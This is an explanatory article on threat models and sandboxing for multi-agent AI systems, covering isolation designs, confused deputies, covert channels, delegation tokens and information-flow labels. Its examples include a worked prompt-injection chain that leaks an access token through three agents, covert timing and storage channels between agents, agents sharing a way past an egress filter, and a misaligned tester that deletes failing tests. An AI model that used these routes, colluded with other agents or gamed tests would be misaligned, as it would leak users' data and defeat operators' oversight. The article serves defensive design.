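# Sandboxing and threat models for multi-agent AI systems

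## What agents, sandboxes and threat models are

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes, networks and credentials a program can reach. Operators put AI agents into sandboxes because agents run commands that no person has read beforehand, often on machines that also hold passwords, private source code or customers' data. Designers built most of these sandboxes for a single agent, but many current systems contain several agents, sometimes thousands, which pass work and messages to one another. The difference has practical consequences. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Whether a sandbox is adequate depends on a threat model, a statement of what the defender wants to protect, from whom, what that adversary can do, and what the defender assumes is safe.

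### Agents and sub-agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it, the harness, turns some of its output into actions. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is any function the harness makes available to the model, such as reading a file, running a shell command or fetching a web page.

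In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles the operator's instructions, the task, the tool descriptions and a record of everything so far. This text is the model's context, and the most text the model can take in at once is its context window. The model reasons in writing and then writes out a tool call, such as a request to run the test suite. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, stresses the feedback from the environment at each step and notes that developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of turns. The model has no direct access to files. The harness acts on them with whatever permissions its operator gave it, so anyone who can influence the text in the context has some influence over the actions.

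*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a typical job in which an agent must implement a feature in a large repository, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal that the maintainers merge the change. A single agent would search the code, edit files, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. Three agents could split the same job. A planner reads the request, works out which files need to change and assigns the work. A coder edits the files, and a tester runs the test suite and reports any failures. The planner is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to others. The coder and the tester are its sub-agents, and the planner is their parent.

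The planner creates, or "spawns", a sub-agent by making a tool call. The planner writes a task description, and the harness starts a second loop with a fresh context, its own list of tools and that description as its instructions. When the sub-agent finishes, the harness adds the sub-agent's report to the planner's context, as it would the output of a shell command.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a working system of this type. A lead agent plans a search and spawns sub-agents to carry out parts of it in parallel. Anthropic found that each sub-agent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. With vaguer instructions, several of them ran the same searches. The lead agent waited for each batch to finish, and the sub-agents could not coordinate with each other. The system used about fifteen times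 as many tokens (the units in which models process text) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic considered the extra token use worthwhile for valuable tasks because the system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal evaluation.

The orchestrator chooses the number of sub-agents and their tasks while the job is running. Early versions of Anthropic's system spawned 50 sub-agents for simple queries. An operator who writes a sandbox policy in advance may therefore not know how many agents it will cover or what each will do.

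### What a sandbox restricts

The most common way to control a coding agent is to have the user approve its actions. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's in-house attack team, warns that users get into the habit of approving without reading. It also explains that filtering tool calls is not enough, because a filter can inspect the command an agent submits but not what other programs do once that command starts them. Operating system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

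Those controls apply to processes, files, resources, credentials and the network. Limits on processes stop a program from interfering with others on the machine and cap how many processes it can start. Limits on files usually give a coding agent access to its workspace and little else. NVIDIA treats writing outside the workspace as an escape route because some files there run automatically outside the sandbox. A shell's start-up file, for example, runs the next time the user opens a terminal. The agent's configuration files need protection even inside the workspace, since some define commands that run unsandboxed. Limits on resources such as memory and processor time keep a runaway program from exhausting them.

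An agent that can read a credential, such as a password or an access token, can also leak it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a way to let an agent use a credential without seeing it. The sandbox holds only a placeholder. When a request leaves for an approved host, a proxy outside the sandbox (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real value. The proxy also removes the real value from any response.

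Sandboxes also differ in how much they share with the host, the machine they run on. The most important component is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and the network. Programs request access to these through system calls. Linux has about 350 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind any of them may let an attacker take over the host. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) orders the main designs by how much of the operating system's work stays in the host's kernel.

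An ordinary process leaves all of it there. A process sandbox keeps that arrangement and adds rules that the kernel enforces. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents one built for coding agents. A container is a group of processes with a private view of files, other processes and the network, plus a cap on resources, but it still uses the host's kernel directly. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel. The best-known example, Google's gVisor, answers most of the sandboxed program's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, boots a complete guest kernel behind a boundary that the processor enforces. Amazon's Firecracker is the usual example, and *SideKernel* (2026) lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services that host agent sandboxes, among Firecracker's users.

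| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | System calls open to the host's kernel | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process with kernel rules (Sandlock) | The kernel, and whatever files and network the rules allow | Depends on the rules | about 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | All except 44 | about 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but only through gVisor's own | 53, or 68 with host networking | about 200 ms |
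| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware, and a monitor process that runs on the host's kernel | 36 | about 100 ms |

The system-call counts come from Anjali and colleagues and describe 2020 versions. The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock and so have an interest in the comparison. *Firecracker*, a paper by that system's developers, claims a boot time under 125 milliseconds, which is consistent with Wang and Zheng's figure. Start-up time matters because a coding agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and a delay on each one gives developers a reason to choose weaker isolation.

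A sandbox that leaves fewer system calls open can still make the host's kernel run more code. When Anjali and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on each platform, the host's kernel executed 63,163 lines of code under plain Linux, 77,392 under Firecracker and 91,161 under gVisor. The benchmarks were harmless workloads, so these counts measure the code that normal use exercises, not the code that a hostile program could attack. The number of layers matters more against an attack. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code.

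A virtual machine, however strong, does not stop an agent from sending a secret out over a connection it is allowed to open. An egress allowlist limits where the agent can send data by listing the permitted destinations for network traffic leaving the sandbox and refusing all others. A coding agent's list might contain the model provider, a package registry and the server that hosts the repository. A proxy or a filter on addresses and ports usually enforces the list. NVIDIA also advises restricting which servers the sandbox can use to look up domain names, because an attacker can smuggle data out inside the lookups.

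An allowlist controls where traffic goes but has much less control over what it carries. Wang and Zheng point out that a program allowed to contact a model provider's address may be able to reach something the attacker controls through it. They propose rules for the method, host and path of each web request. These rules work on encrypted traffic only if the sandboxed program accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt its connections.

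### A threat model for one coding agent

*SideKernel* ranks containers below microVMs for isolation, but does not rank microVMs against Seatbelt, a policy mechanism inside the macOS kernel, because that comparison depends on the threat model. A threat model covers the assets, the adversary, the adversary's powers and the assumptions. Wang and Zheng set out a threat model for an agent on a developer's own machine, and NVIDIA's list of attacks supplies much of the detail.

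The assets are the developer's login keys, the tokens in configuration files, the private source code, and the integrity of the repository and the machine. The adversary is an outsider who wants to steal or corrupt these assets and has no account on the machine. This adversary can publish a software package, edit a web page or submit a pull request, and so choose some of the text the agent reads and some of the code it runs. The adversary can also operate servers to receive stolen data. Wang and Zheng trust the host's kernel, the sandbox's supervising program and the harness. They leave out kernel bugs, side channels (leaks through timing and other physical effects) and attackers who already hold privileges on the machine. A defender who worries about kernel bugs has a different threat model and would have reason to use a virtual machine.

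Most of the adversary's power comes from prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. For example, a file in a repository might contain a sentence telling any AI assistant to send the project's access tokens to a certain address. The model receives this sentence in the same context as the developer's request, and nothing in the loop reliably separates the two. NVIDIA ranks this indirect form of prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents, and lists repositories, pull requests, version histories and tool server replies among its sources.

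Wang and Zheng argue that the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one context. They concede that confining a single sandbox cannot separate these three, because a legitimate step often needs all of them. They propose splitting the task into stages with different limits, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access.

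### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Dividing a task in this way applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder formulated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. A tester needs to read and run the code, but it does not need the token that publishes a release. If the tester never holds that token, an attacker who takes over the tester does not get it.

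Least privilege limits the damage, but a program can still do harm with permissions it needs. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
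2. The engineers wanted statistics on how people used the language, so they had the compiler write them to a file in SYSX. To make this possible they gave the compiler a licence to write in its own directory.
3. The billing records were in the same directory, in a file named BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and agreed. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

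The user had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. This made the compiler a confused deputy, a program with legitimate permissions that is induced to use them by someone who lacks them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the engineers. When the compiler opened a file, it could not indicate which authority it was using.

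Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse to write to files in other directories, since users had good reasons to write there. Checking for the name BILL would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed that, instead of a file name, the user give the compiler an unforgeable token that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. Users cannot hand over a token they do not have. In computer security, such a token is called a "capability", which is unrelated to the use of the word for what an AI model is able to do.

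A coding agent that reads a stranger's text while holding a developer's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler, and arguably a worse one. The compiler's programmers knew which line of code served the user and which served the engineers, but a model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's as text in the same context. The sandbox may not help here, because the policy can permit every action the agent takes.

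### What the single-agent model takes for granted

The threat model above also rests on three assumptions, left unstated because they are close to true with one agent. One is that there is a single principal, Saltzer and Schroeder's term for an entity to which a system grants authorizations and which it can hold accountable. The agent is assumed to act for one developer under one account, so every action in the log is the agent's. If the planner, the coder and the tester share an account, the log may not show which of them published a change.

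It assumes a single context, where everything the agent has read is in one transcript that an operator can inspect, and outside material arrives only through tools. With three agents, there are three transcripts. The tester's report reaches the planner as a message from a fellow agent, even when the tester copied part of it from a stranger's file.

It also assumes that nobody else is inside the sandbox. The adversary starts outside, and the sandbox protects the boundary between its contents and the host. The gVisor documentation states that an intruder who takes over a program in the sandbox keeps access to everything the sandbox may reach, so different customers' workloads should run in different sandboxes. This advice is easy to follow for unrelated customers, but harder to apply to a coder and a tester that share a workspace because they are working on the same feature. The coder can write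 a file that the tester will then execute.

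## How adding agents changes the threat model

Separate sandboxes for a coding agent and a testing agent would protect each agent's files from the other, but they would still have to exchange work, and any permitted exchange can carry an attack. A threat model for a multi-agent system therefore has to cover what agents can do to one another and consider more than one adversary.

### Four adversaries

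An outsider who acts through content has the same powers as in the single-agent model. With several agents, however, text planted on a web page can affect an agent that never opened the page. Suppose the planted text claims that the signature check is causing the tests to fail, and the tester repeats this in its report. The planner then sees only the tester's paraphrase, which breaks the single-agent model's assumption of a single context.

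One compromised agent breaks the assumption that no attacker is inside the sandbox. If the tester follows the attacker's instructions, the attacker can use the tester's files and credentials and send the planner messages in the format it expects. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), a draft threat-modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compares compromised agents to insiders with legitimate credentials. Blocking the web page at this point does not remove the instructions from the tester's context or from any file the tester has copied them into.

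A misaligned agent can cause harm without an attacker. *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a list of threats to agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes this threat. For example, a tester told to make the test suite pass might delete the failing tests. This breaks the assumption of a single principal, because the agent uses the developer's account but its actions no longer serve the developer. Screening the agent's inputs for hostile text cannot help, because they contain none. A rule that the tester may not change the tests works whatever the cause. Other agents make the problem harder, because a misaligned planner could split a forbidden job into parts that each look harmless to the sub-agent doing them.

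When designers give each agent its own sandbox, they assume that the agents' permissions and checks stay separate. Agents that collude, whether they are compromised, misaligned or a mixture of both, break this assumption. If a coding agent and a testing agent collude, the tester's approval is no evidence that the code is safe, and the operator has to treat their two sets of permissions as one.

Different adversaries can leave identical logs. A testing agent that posts an access token in public may have followed malicious instructions on a web page, obeyed a compromised planning agent, or posted the token because that was the quickest way to finish its task. Blocking the web page helps only in the first case.

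### Routes from one agent to another

Messages are the most obvious way for an attack to spread between agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can forward, summarize and amplify one another's messages and store them in shared memory. Each summary may drop some of the evidence of where a claim came from. Agents may also be more vulnerable to messages from other agents. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which more agents were compromised by a fellow agent than by ordinary prompt injection.

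A harness that starts a sub-agent with a copy of the parent agent's context, instead of a fresh one, also copies any secrets and planted instructions that context contains. The sub-agent may then be compromised before it reads anything from outside.

A parent agent may also delegate credentials along with a task. OWASP warns about roles that agents inherit while running, and advises operators to prevent agents from delegating privileges to one another unless a predefined workflow authorizes it. *OWASP ASI07*, a commentary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, describes a replay attack in which an old delegation message restores access that its originator has since lost. An agent can also benefit from a credential it never receives by asking the agent that holds it to act, which makes the holder a confused deputy. Rules that narrow permissions with each delegation do not prevent this, because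 no permission is delegated.

One agent can affect another through shared files and services without sending it a message, as when a testing agent runs a build script that a coding agent wrote. A shared service is a component that several sandboxes can contact, such as a package store. A package that one agent uploads may run in every sandbox that installs it, and it stays in the store after the agent has stopped. Jing and colleagues warn that shared memory makes a compromise much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

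The power to create agents multiplies any per-agent limit. If an operator allows each agent 100 web requests, an agent that can spawn 50 sub-agents effectively has 5,100. An attacker could also use the power to stop agents, for example by shutting down a testing agent before it reports a problem. An orchestrator often has both powers. In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) identifies the takeover of a higher-level agent as the threat to hierarchical systems, because the attacker then also controls the agents below it.

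### The confinement problem and covert channels

An operator could find most of these routes by reading the configuration, but there are others that nobody set up. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) is the classic account of them. In it, a customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson calls a service, on confidential data. The operating system already stops the service from reading anything else. The confinement problem is to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner.

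Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are plain. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file, or send a message. It can also encode a few bits in its bill. A subtler leak uses the locks that prevent one program from opening a file while another is writing to it:

1. The service and a program of its owner's settle on a file that both may open.
2. To send a 1, the service opens the file and keeps it open. To send a 0, it leaves the file closed.
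3. The owner's program tries to open the file. An error means 1 and success means 0.
4. Locks on two more files act as clocks, so that each side can tell when the other has finished with a bit.

The file locks can carry a stream of bits even though the file's contents never change. In Lampson's last example, which needs no file, the service varies how much it computes and reads from disk, and another program measures the effect on the machine's speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code can make it reliable. Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for channels like this one, which no one designed to carry information, and classed the file locks as storage channels. Security researchers now use the term for both.

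Putting agents in separate containers does not guarantee that they can't communicate. Containers on the same host share its kernel, and virtual machines share its processor, so heavy work in one can cause a measurable delay in another. Sandboxes on different machines may still use the same package store, where one agent can leave a message for another in the name of a package. Each of these is an unintended channel, a route that agents can use to exchange information although it wasn't designed for that.

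A timing channel needs a sender and a receiver that both follow the scheme, so it is mainly useful to agents acting together. Wang and Zheng leave timing leaks out of their threat model, which is reasonable for one agent and an outside thief but harder to defend for a group of agents. Storage channels are the more pressing worry with language models, because the receiver does not need to know a code. An agent that comes across a plain English instruction in a package description may follow it.

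Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, but he dismissed it as "quite impractical". He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, which requires the customer to confine any program that a confined program calls, unless the customer trusts it. To block covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour match a pattern chosen by the customer, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that this would slow performance unreasonably, although the other channels could be closed with little overhead.

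Lampson also suggested the easier option of accepting some leakage but limiting its rate. A limit protects large assets better than small ones. At one bit per second, a megabyte of source code takes about three months to leak, but a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes.

### A reader, a coder and a publisher

The permitted routes alone are enough to cause a leak. The dangerous combination that Wang and Zheng describe comes from Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which advises users not to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent.

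Suppose an operator tests three agents for this combination. The reader fetches bug reports from the web and has no private files. The coder works on a private repository and has no network access. The publisher posts release notes on a public site and can neither browse nor open the repository. No agent has all three ingredients, so each passes. An attacker can still get the data out:

1. The attacker files a bug report which claims that the bug appears only with certain settings, and asks for the configuration file to be quoted in the description of the fix.
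2. The reader summarizes the report for the coder and includes the request.
3. The coder fixes the bug and quotes the file, which contains an access token.
4. The publisher turns the description into a release note and posts it.

Every agent stayed within its own permissions, so the sandboxes had nothing to block. The weakness was in the messages, which the operator's test did not cover.

A better test uses the relation "can influence", where one thing can influence another if it can change what the other does or contains. The operator lists the direct links, then adds a link from A to C wherever A can influence B and B can influence C, repeating until no new links appear. The result is the relation's transitive closure. An agent's row in that closure lists its reach, which is everything it can affect directly or through other agents and services. Lampson's rule of transitivity rests on the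 same reasoning, since confining one program is pointless if it can act through an unconfined one.

| Starting point | Influences directly | Influences through others |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Reader | Coder, private files, publisher, public site |
| Reader | Coder | Private files, publisher, public site |
| Coder | Private files, publisher | Public site |
| Private files | Coder | Publisher, public site |
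| Publisher | Public site | Nothing further |

The six direct links produce ten indirect ones. Two of these explain the leak, because they let the web page influence the coder and the private files influence the public site. The table also helps in choosing which link to cut. Cutting the link from coder to publisher keeps the private files from reaching the public site, but the web page can still corrupt the source code. If the link from reader to coder is cut instead, the web page reaches only the reader.

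The table leaves out replies, which add risk. If the coder can send the reader a question, private data can reach an agent that makes web requests. Willison counts any web request as a possible way to leak data, because the URL can contain stolen text. Together, the reader and the coder then complete the trifecta, even without the publisher. Willison reports a similar attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny print on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The model gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, then had a browser sub-agent send them out by visiting a malicious site.

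The closure describes the worst case: a path in it means that an attack is possible, but any agent on the path may ignore the planted text. If each of the three agents passed the text on half the time, one attempt in eight would succeed, although an attacker who can file many bug reports gets many attempts. The closure can also miss paths, because the list of direct links it is built from is likely to omit unintended channels. Wang and Zheng make the list easier to draw up by joining differently confined stages with explicit pipes. This lets an operator see every intended link, but a pipe still carries whatever the stage before it writes.

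### What happens with a thousand agents

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 0.5% chance of failing on a given job, where failing means following a planted instruction or breaking one of the operator's rules. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents fails is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 4.9% for 10 agents, 39.4% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000. To keep the chance below 5% for 1,000 agents, the operator would need agents that fail about once in 19,500 jobs, roughly a hundredth of the original rate.

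An operator of 1,000 such agents should expect about five failures per job, and the damage from each depends on what the failed agent can affect. If each agent can affect only its own workspace, five failures spoil five workspaces. If all the agents can write to a package store that they all install from, one failure may affect all 1,000 agents. The store links every agent to every other through 1,000 connections, each of which looks harmless on its own, whereas direct links between all pairs would take 499,500.

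Independent failure is a poor assumption for copies of one model. The copies have the same weights and often the same instructions and tools, so text that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Their behaviour still varies, partly because their contexts differ and partly because models do not respond identically every time. Their failures therefore fall somewhere between fully independent and perfectly correlated. If all 1,000 copies always failed together or not at all, the chance of any failure on a job would be only 0.5%. The average would still be five failed agents per job, but most jobs would have no failures and a few would have 1,000.

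Correlated failure also weakens checks by other agents. If the coder and the tester each fail on one job in 200, and their failures are independent, both fail on one job in 40,000. But if the tester fails whenever the coder does, the review catches none of the coder's failures, and both fail on one job in 200. Using a different model for the tester should restore some independence, though models trained on similar data may share weaknesses.

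When agents can communicate, all of them can use the best attempt that any one of them makes. Suppose each of 1,000 agents independently has a 0.5% chance of finding a way past an egress filter. If they cannot communicate, about five will find one. If they share a message board, one agent that finds a method can post it for the rest, so there is a 99.3% chance that all 1,000 will have it. Variety among the agents makes it likely that at least one finds a method, and they are still similar enough for the others to reuse it easily.

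### How published taxonomies treat the boundary between agents

Several organizations have published lists of threats to agents, and the lists differ in how they separate one agent from another. Huang designed MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, because he found older methods inadequate. He notes that STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of threat types, does not explicitly consider interactions between AI agents, and he lists collusion among the gaps. The original MAESTRO divides a system into seven layers, from the foundation model up to the "agent ecosystem", where agents meet users and applications. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then across layers. However, two agents built the same way occupy the same layers, so the layers do not separate them.

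Huang covers interaction between agents mainly in a list of design patterns. For multi-agent systems, he names attacks on the communication channel and on agents' identities, and recommends secure protocols, mutual authentication and input validation. Authentication can show which agent sent a message, but not whether an attacker's instructions have reached that agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's 2026 draft expands the framework to ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity.

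OWASP's lists match the four adversaries more closely. Of the seventeen threats in *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, four directly concern dealings between agents: poisoned communication, rogue agents, human attacks on delegation and trust, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents. The entry on rogue agents includes "infectious backdoors", in which one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others. OWASP recommends countering poisoned communication by requiring several agents to agree before a critical decision. This offers little protection if the agents are copies of one model, because they can all make the same mistake.

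OWASP later condensed its work into ten entries. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced them with examples from real incidents. Three entries concern relations between agents: insecure communication, cascading failures and rogue agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines rogue agents as either compromised or misaligned, which combines two adversaries that call for different defences. A cascading failure is an error that spreads from one agent to others, and SC Media mentions feedback loops and spread between customers among its symptoms. This definition covers errors that pass between agents, but copies of a model can also make the same mistake at the same moment without passing it to each other.

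*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) reports gaps in an earlier OWASP document that applies the seventeen-threat list to groups of agents. They include unsafe escalation through delegation and covert coordination that emerges without anyone designing it. OWASP's top ten may since have narrowed the second gap. PointGuard AI reads the list's entry on communication as including covert channels that exploit timing or behaviour.

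Jing and colleagues organize their taxonomy by boundaries instead of layers or attacks. One of the five boundaries is between agents. The others are between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, and system and environment. They write that in a well-isolated system, one agent's message remains "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal". They suggest that partitioning memory, separating privileges and monitoring who communicates with whom may stay effective longer than filtering prompts.

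Their scheme suits the reader, coder and publisher better than MAESTRO's layers do, but it classifies each attack by the boundary where isolation first fails. In the example, isolation first fails when the reader accepts an instruction from a web page, so the attack would count as a failure between agent and tool. An operator who repaired only that boundary would leave both messages between the agents unguarded.

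## Theories of trust between agents

To guard the messages between agents, an operator needs a rule for how far one agent may rely on another. Designers have proposed five main kinds of rule: ranking senders, limiting the permissions that agents pass on, labelling data, checking every action, and scoring each agent on its behaviour. Each protects against something different, and working designs often combine several.

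### Trust by rank

The simplest rule is to give each message the authority that its sender has in a hierarchy. Jing and colleagues apply this rule to a single agent, where instructions from the system and its developer should outrank what the user types, which should be treated as a request or data. In a group of agents, the coder and the tester follow the planner's instructions, and the planner treats their reports as information.

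If every agent applied the ranking correctly, text from a low-ranking source could never override an instruction from a higher-ranking one. But the model itself has to apply the ranking, and the model is what prompt injection targets. The rule works only if the model can tell where each passage came from and follows the ranking even when lower-ranking text is persuasive.

It also assumes that senders are the true source of what they send. When the tester repeats a web page's claim that the signature check is breaking the tests, the planner gives the claim the tester's rank. The planner then tells the coder to remove the check. Every agent has followed the ranking, but the coder receives a stranger's idea as an order from the top of the hierarchy.

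### Delegated permissions

Instead of deciding how far to believe a message, an operator can limit what its recipient is able to do. Object-capability security, the tradition of Hardy's unforgeable tokens, treats a permission as something a program holds and can hand on. Attenuation is the rule that a delegated permission may be narrower than the delegator's own, never wider. Combined with least privilege, it gives this formula:

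permissions(child) ⊆ permissions(parent) ∩ needs(task)

A child agent may hold a permission only if its parent holds it and the task requires it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes problems with delegated agents to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long.

Of the formula's two limits, a system can enforce the one set by the parent better than the one set by the task. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves that if each agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, the last agent's permissions are a subset of the first's, however long the chain. No comparable guarantee exists for the limit set by the task. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses Macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer, but whose restrictions no holder can remove. It acknowledges that these tokens cannot determine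 which permissions a request in ordinary language warrants. A person or a model has to make that judgement, and either can get it wrong.

Suppose a planner is allowed to read the repository, write to it, run tests, install packages and publish releases. It delegates a feature to a coder, which delegates the testing to a tester.

| Agent | Its parent holds | Its task needs | It receives |
|---|---|---|---|
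| Coder | Read, write, test, install, publish | Read, write, test, browse the issue tracker | Read, write, test |
| Tester | Read, write, test | Read, test, install | Read, test |

The coder cannot browse the issue tracker because the planner has no such permission to give. The tester needs to install packages and may be unable to run the tests without them. The planner has permission to install packages, but the coder between them does not, so the coder cannot pass that permission to the tester. The planner could grant the permission to the tester directly, or give it to the coder, which doesn't need it, just to pass on. The second fix is tempting in a deep chain, but it violates least privilege for every agent along the way.

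### Tokens that expire or can be revoked

A service that receives a request from an agent needs evidence that someone delegated permission to the agent. Many websites use OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a user give one service limited access to an account at another. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation goes only one step. Without changes, it pushes developers to let agents reuse the user's token or hold a broad, permanent key.

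In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) extend OAuth and its companion login protocol with two new tokens. One identifies the agent, alongside the usual token that identifies the user. The other is a delegation token, signed by the user, that refers to both identities and can state the limits of the task. It should also carry an expiry time or an address where services can check whether it has been revoked. South and colleagues advise against relying on natural language alone to set limits, because people and models may interpret phrases like "sensitive data" differently. They propose that a model translate the user's wishes into formal rules about files and services, which the user then reviews.

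*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies signed tokens to chains of agents. Each token covers one action on one resource. When an agent delegates a token, the new token must cover the same action and resource. It can't last longer or permit more calls than its parent, and it must allow fewer further delegations. Before any call reaches a tool, a gateway follows the chain of tokens from the caller back to the original grant and checks that every link is valid at that moment.

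This last requirement matters when an operator revokes the middle of a chain. Suppose the planner in the example revokes everything it gave the coder:

1. The coder asks to write a file. The gateway finds the revocation and refuses.
2. The tester asks to run the tests. Nobody has revoked the tester's own token, but the gateway follows it back to the coder's and refuses.
3. The planner asks to read the repository. Its permission never depended on the coder, so the gateway agrees.

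Other designs are more lenient. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as one independent path of authorization remains valid. A tester that the planner had also authorized directly could keep working. This avoids interrupting agents that serve several parents, but it also lets a tester keep its access after the coder has misled it.

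Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation does not cancel a request that a service has already accepted or recall information that has already reached someone else. In the example, the coder's files stay in the repository and its messages stay in the tester's context. The gateway also needs current information to enforce a revocation, whereas a signature can be verified without contacting the issuer. Giving the credential a short lifetime limits the damage when that information arrives late. One of AgentCap's sample policies makes a payment token valid for 30 seconds and a single use.

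Many recent designs use attenuation, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this reflects a design intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### Why attenuation does not stop siblings

Attenuation would not have stopped the earlier leak through the coder and the publisher. Even if both were children of one planner and had only permissions that the planner also held, they could still have combined those permissions to post a private file.

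An operator cannot detect this problem with the formula, even by applying it to both children at once, because the union of two subsets of the planner's permissions is still a subset of those permissions.

When a limit is a quantity, sibling agents can together exceed their parent's limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. To prevent this, agents can share a count and reserve an item from it before buying. Checking the count and reserving the item must happen in one indivisible step, or both agents could reserve the last item. If a purchase times out, the system should treat the item as possibly bought until the shop confirms what happened. Ordinary software can retry with the same reference number, which lets the shop recognize a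 duplicate. An agent may instead reword the order or switch to another tool, and the reference number then no longer matches.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, addresses combined permissions by recording the kinds of action taken during a session. A gateway refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an external message. The record belongs to the session rather than to one agent, so it can cover sibling agents. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list of forbidden combinations is complete and stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway admits actions one at a time.

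The rule's protection depends on how complete the list is. Muruaga tested the rule on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. With the full list, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When he removed one pair, 39.9% of them succeeded. The design also permits an attacker to read the data in one session and send it in another.

A leak and a legitimate release can involve the same two actions. Once the coder has read the private repository, the rule blocks every post by the publisher, including harmless release notes. Muruaga allows exemptions, based on the user's declared purpose, for pairs of actions that the task requires. Here, an exemption would allow both the release notes and the leak.

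### Labels that travel with the data

To distinguish a leak from legitimate output, a system has to track the data. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and restricting where data with that label may go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the approach to Denning's 1976 work on flows between security classes. *SPA* (2026) restates two older rules for agents. The secrecy rule, based on Bell and LaPadula's work, keeps sensitive data from destinations not authorized to receive it. The integrity rule, based on Biba's, keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

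*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how labels combine. A secrecy label can list the people who may read the data, and an integrity label can list the people who could have written it. When a system merges two pieces of data, it takes the intersection of the readers and the union of the writers.

Suppose a tester summarizes a public bug report together with a private configuration file. Anyone may read the report, and anyone could have written it. Only two developers may read or write the file. Only those two developers may therefore read the summary, but anyone could have written part of it. The summary is both secret and untrusted, although the report was only untrusted and the file was only secret.

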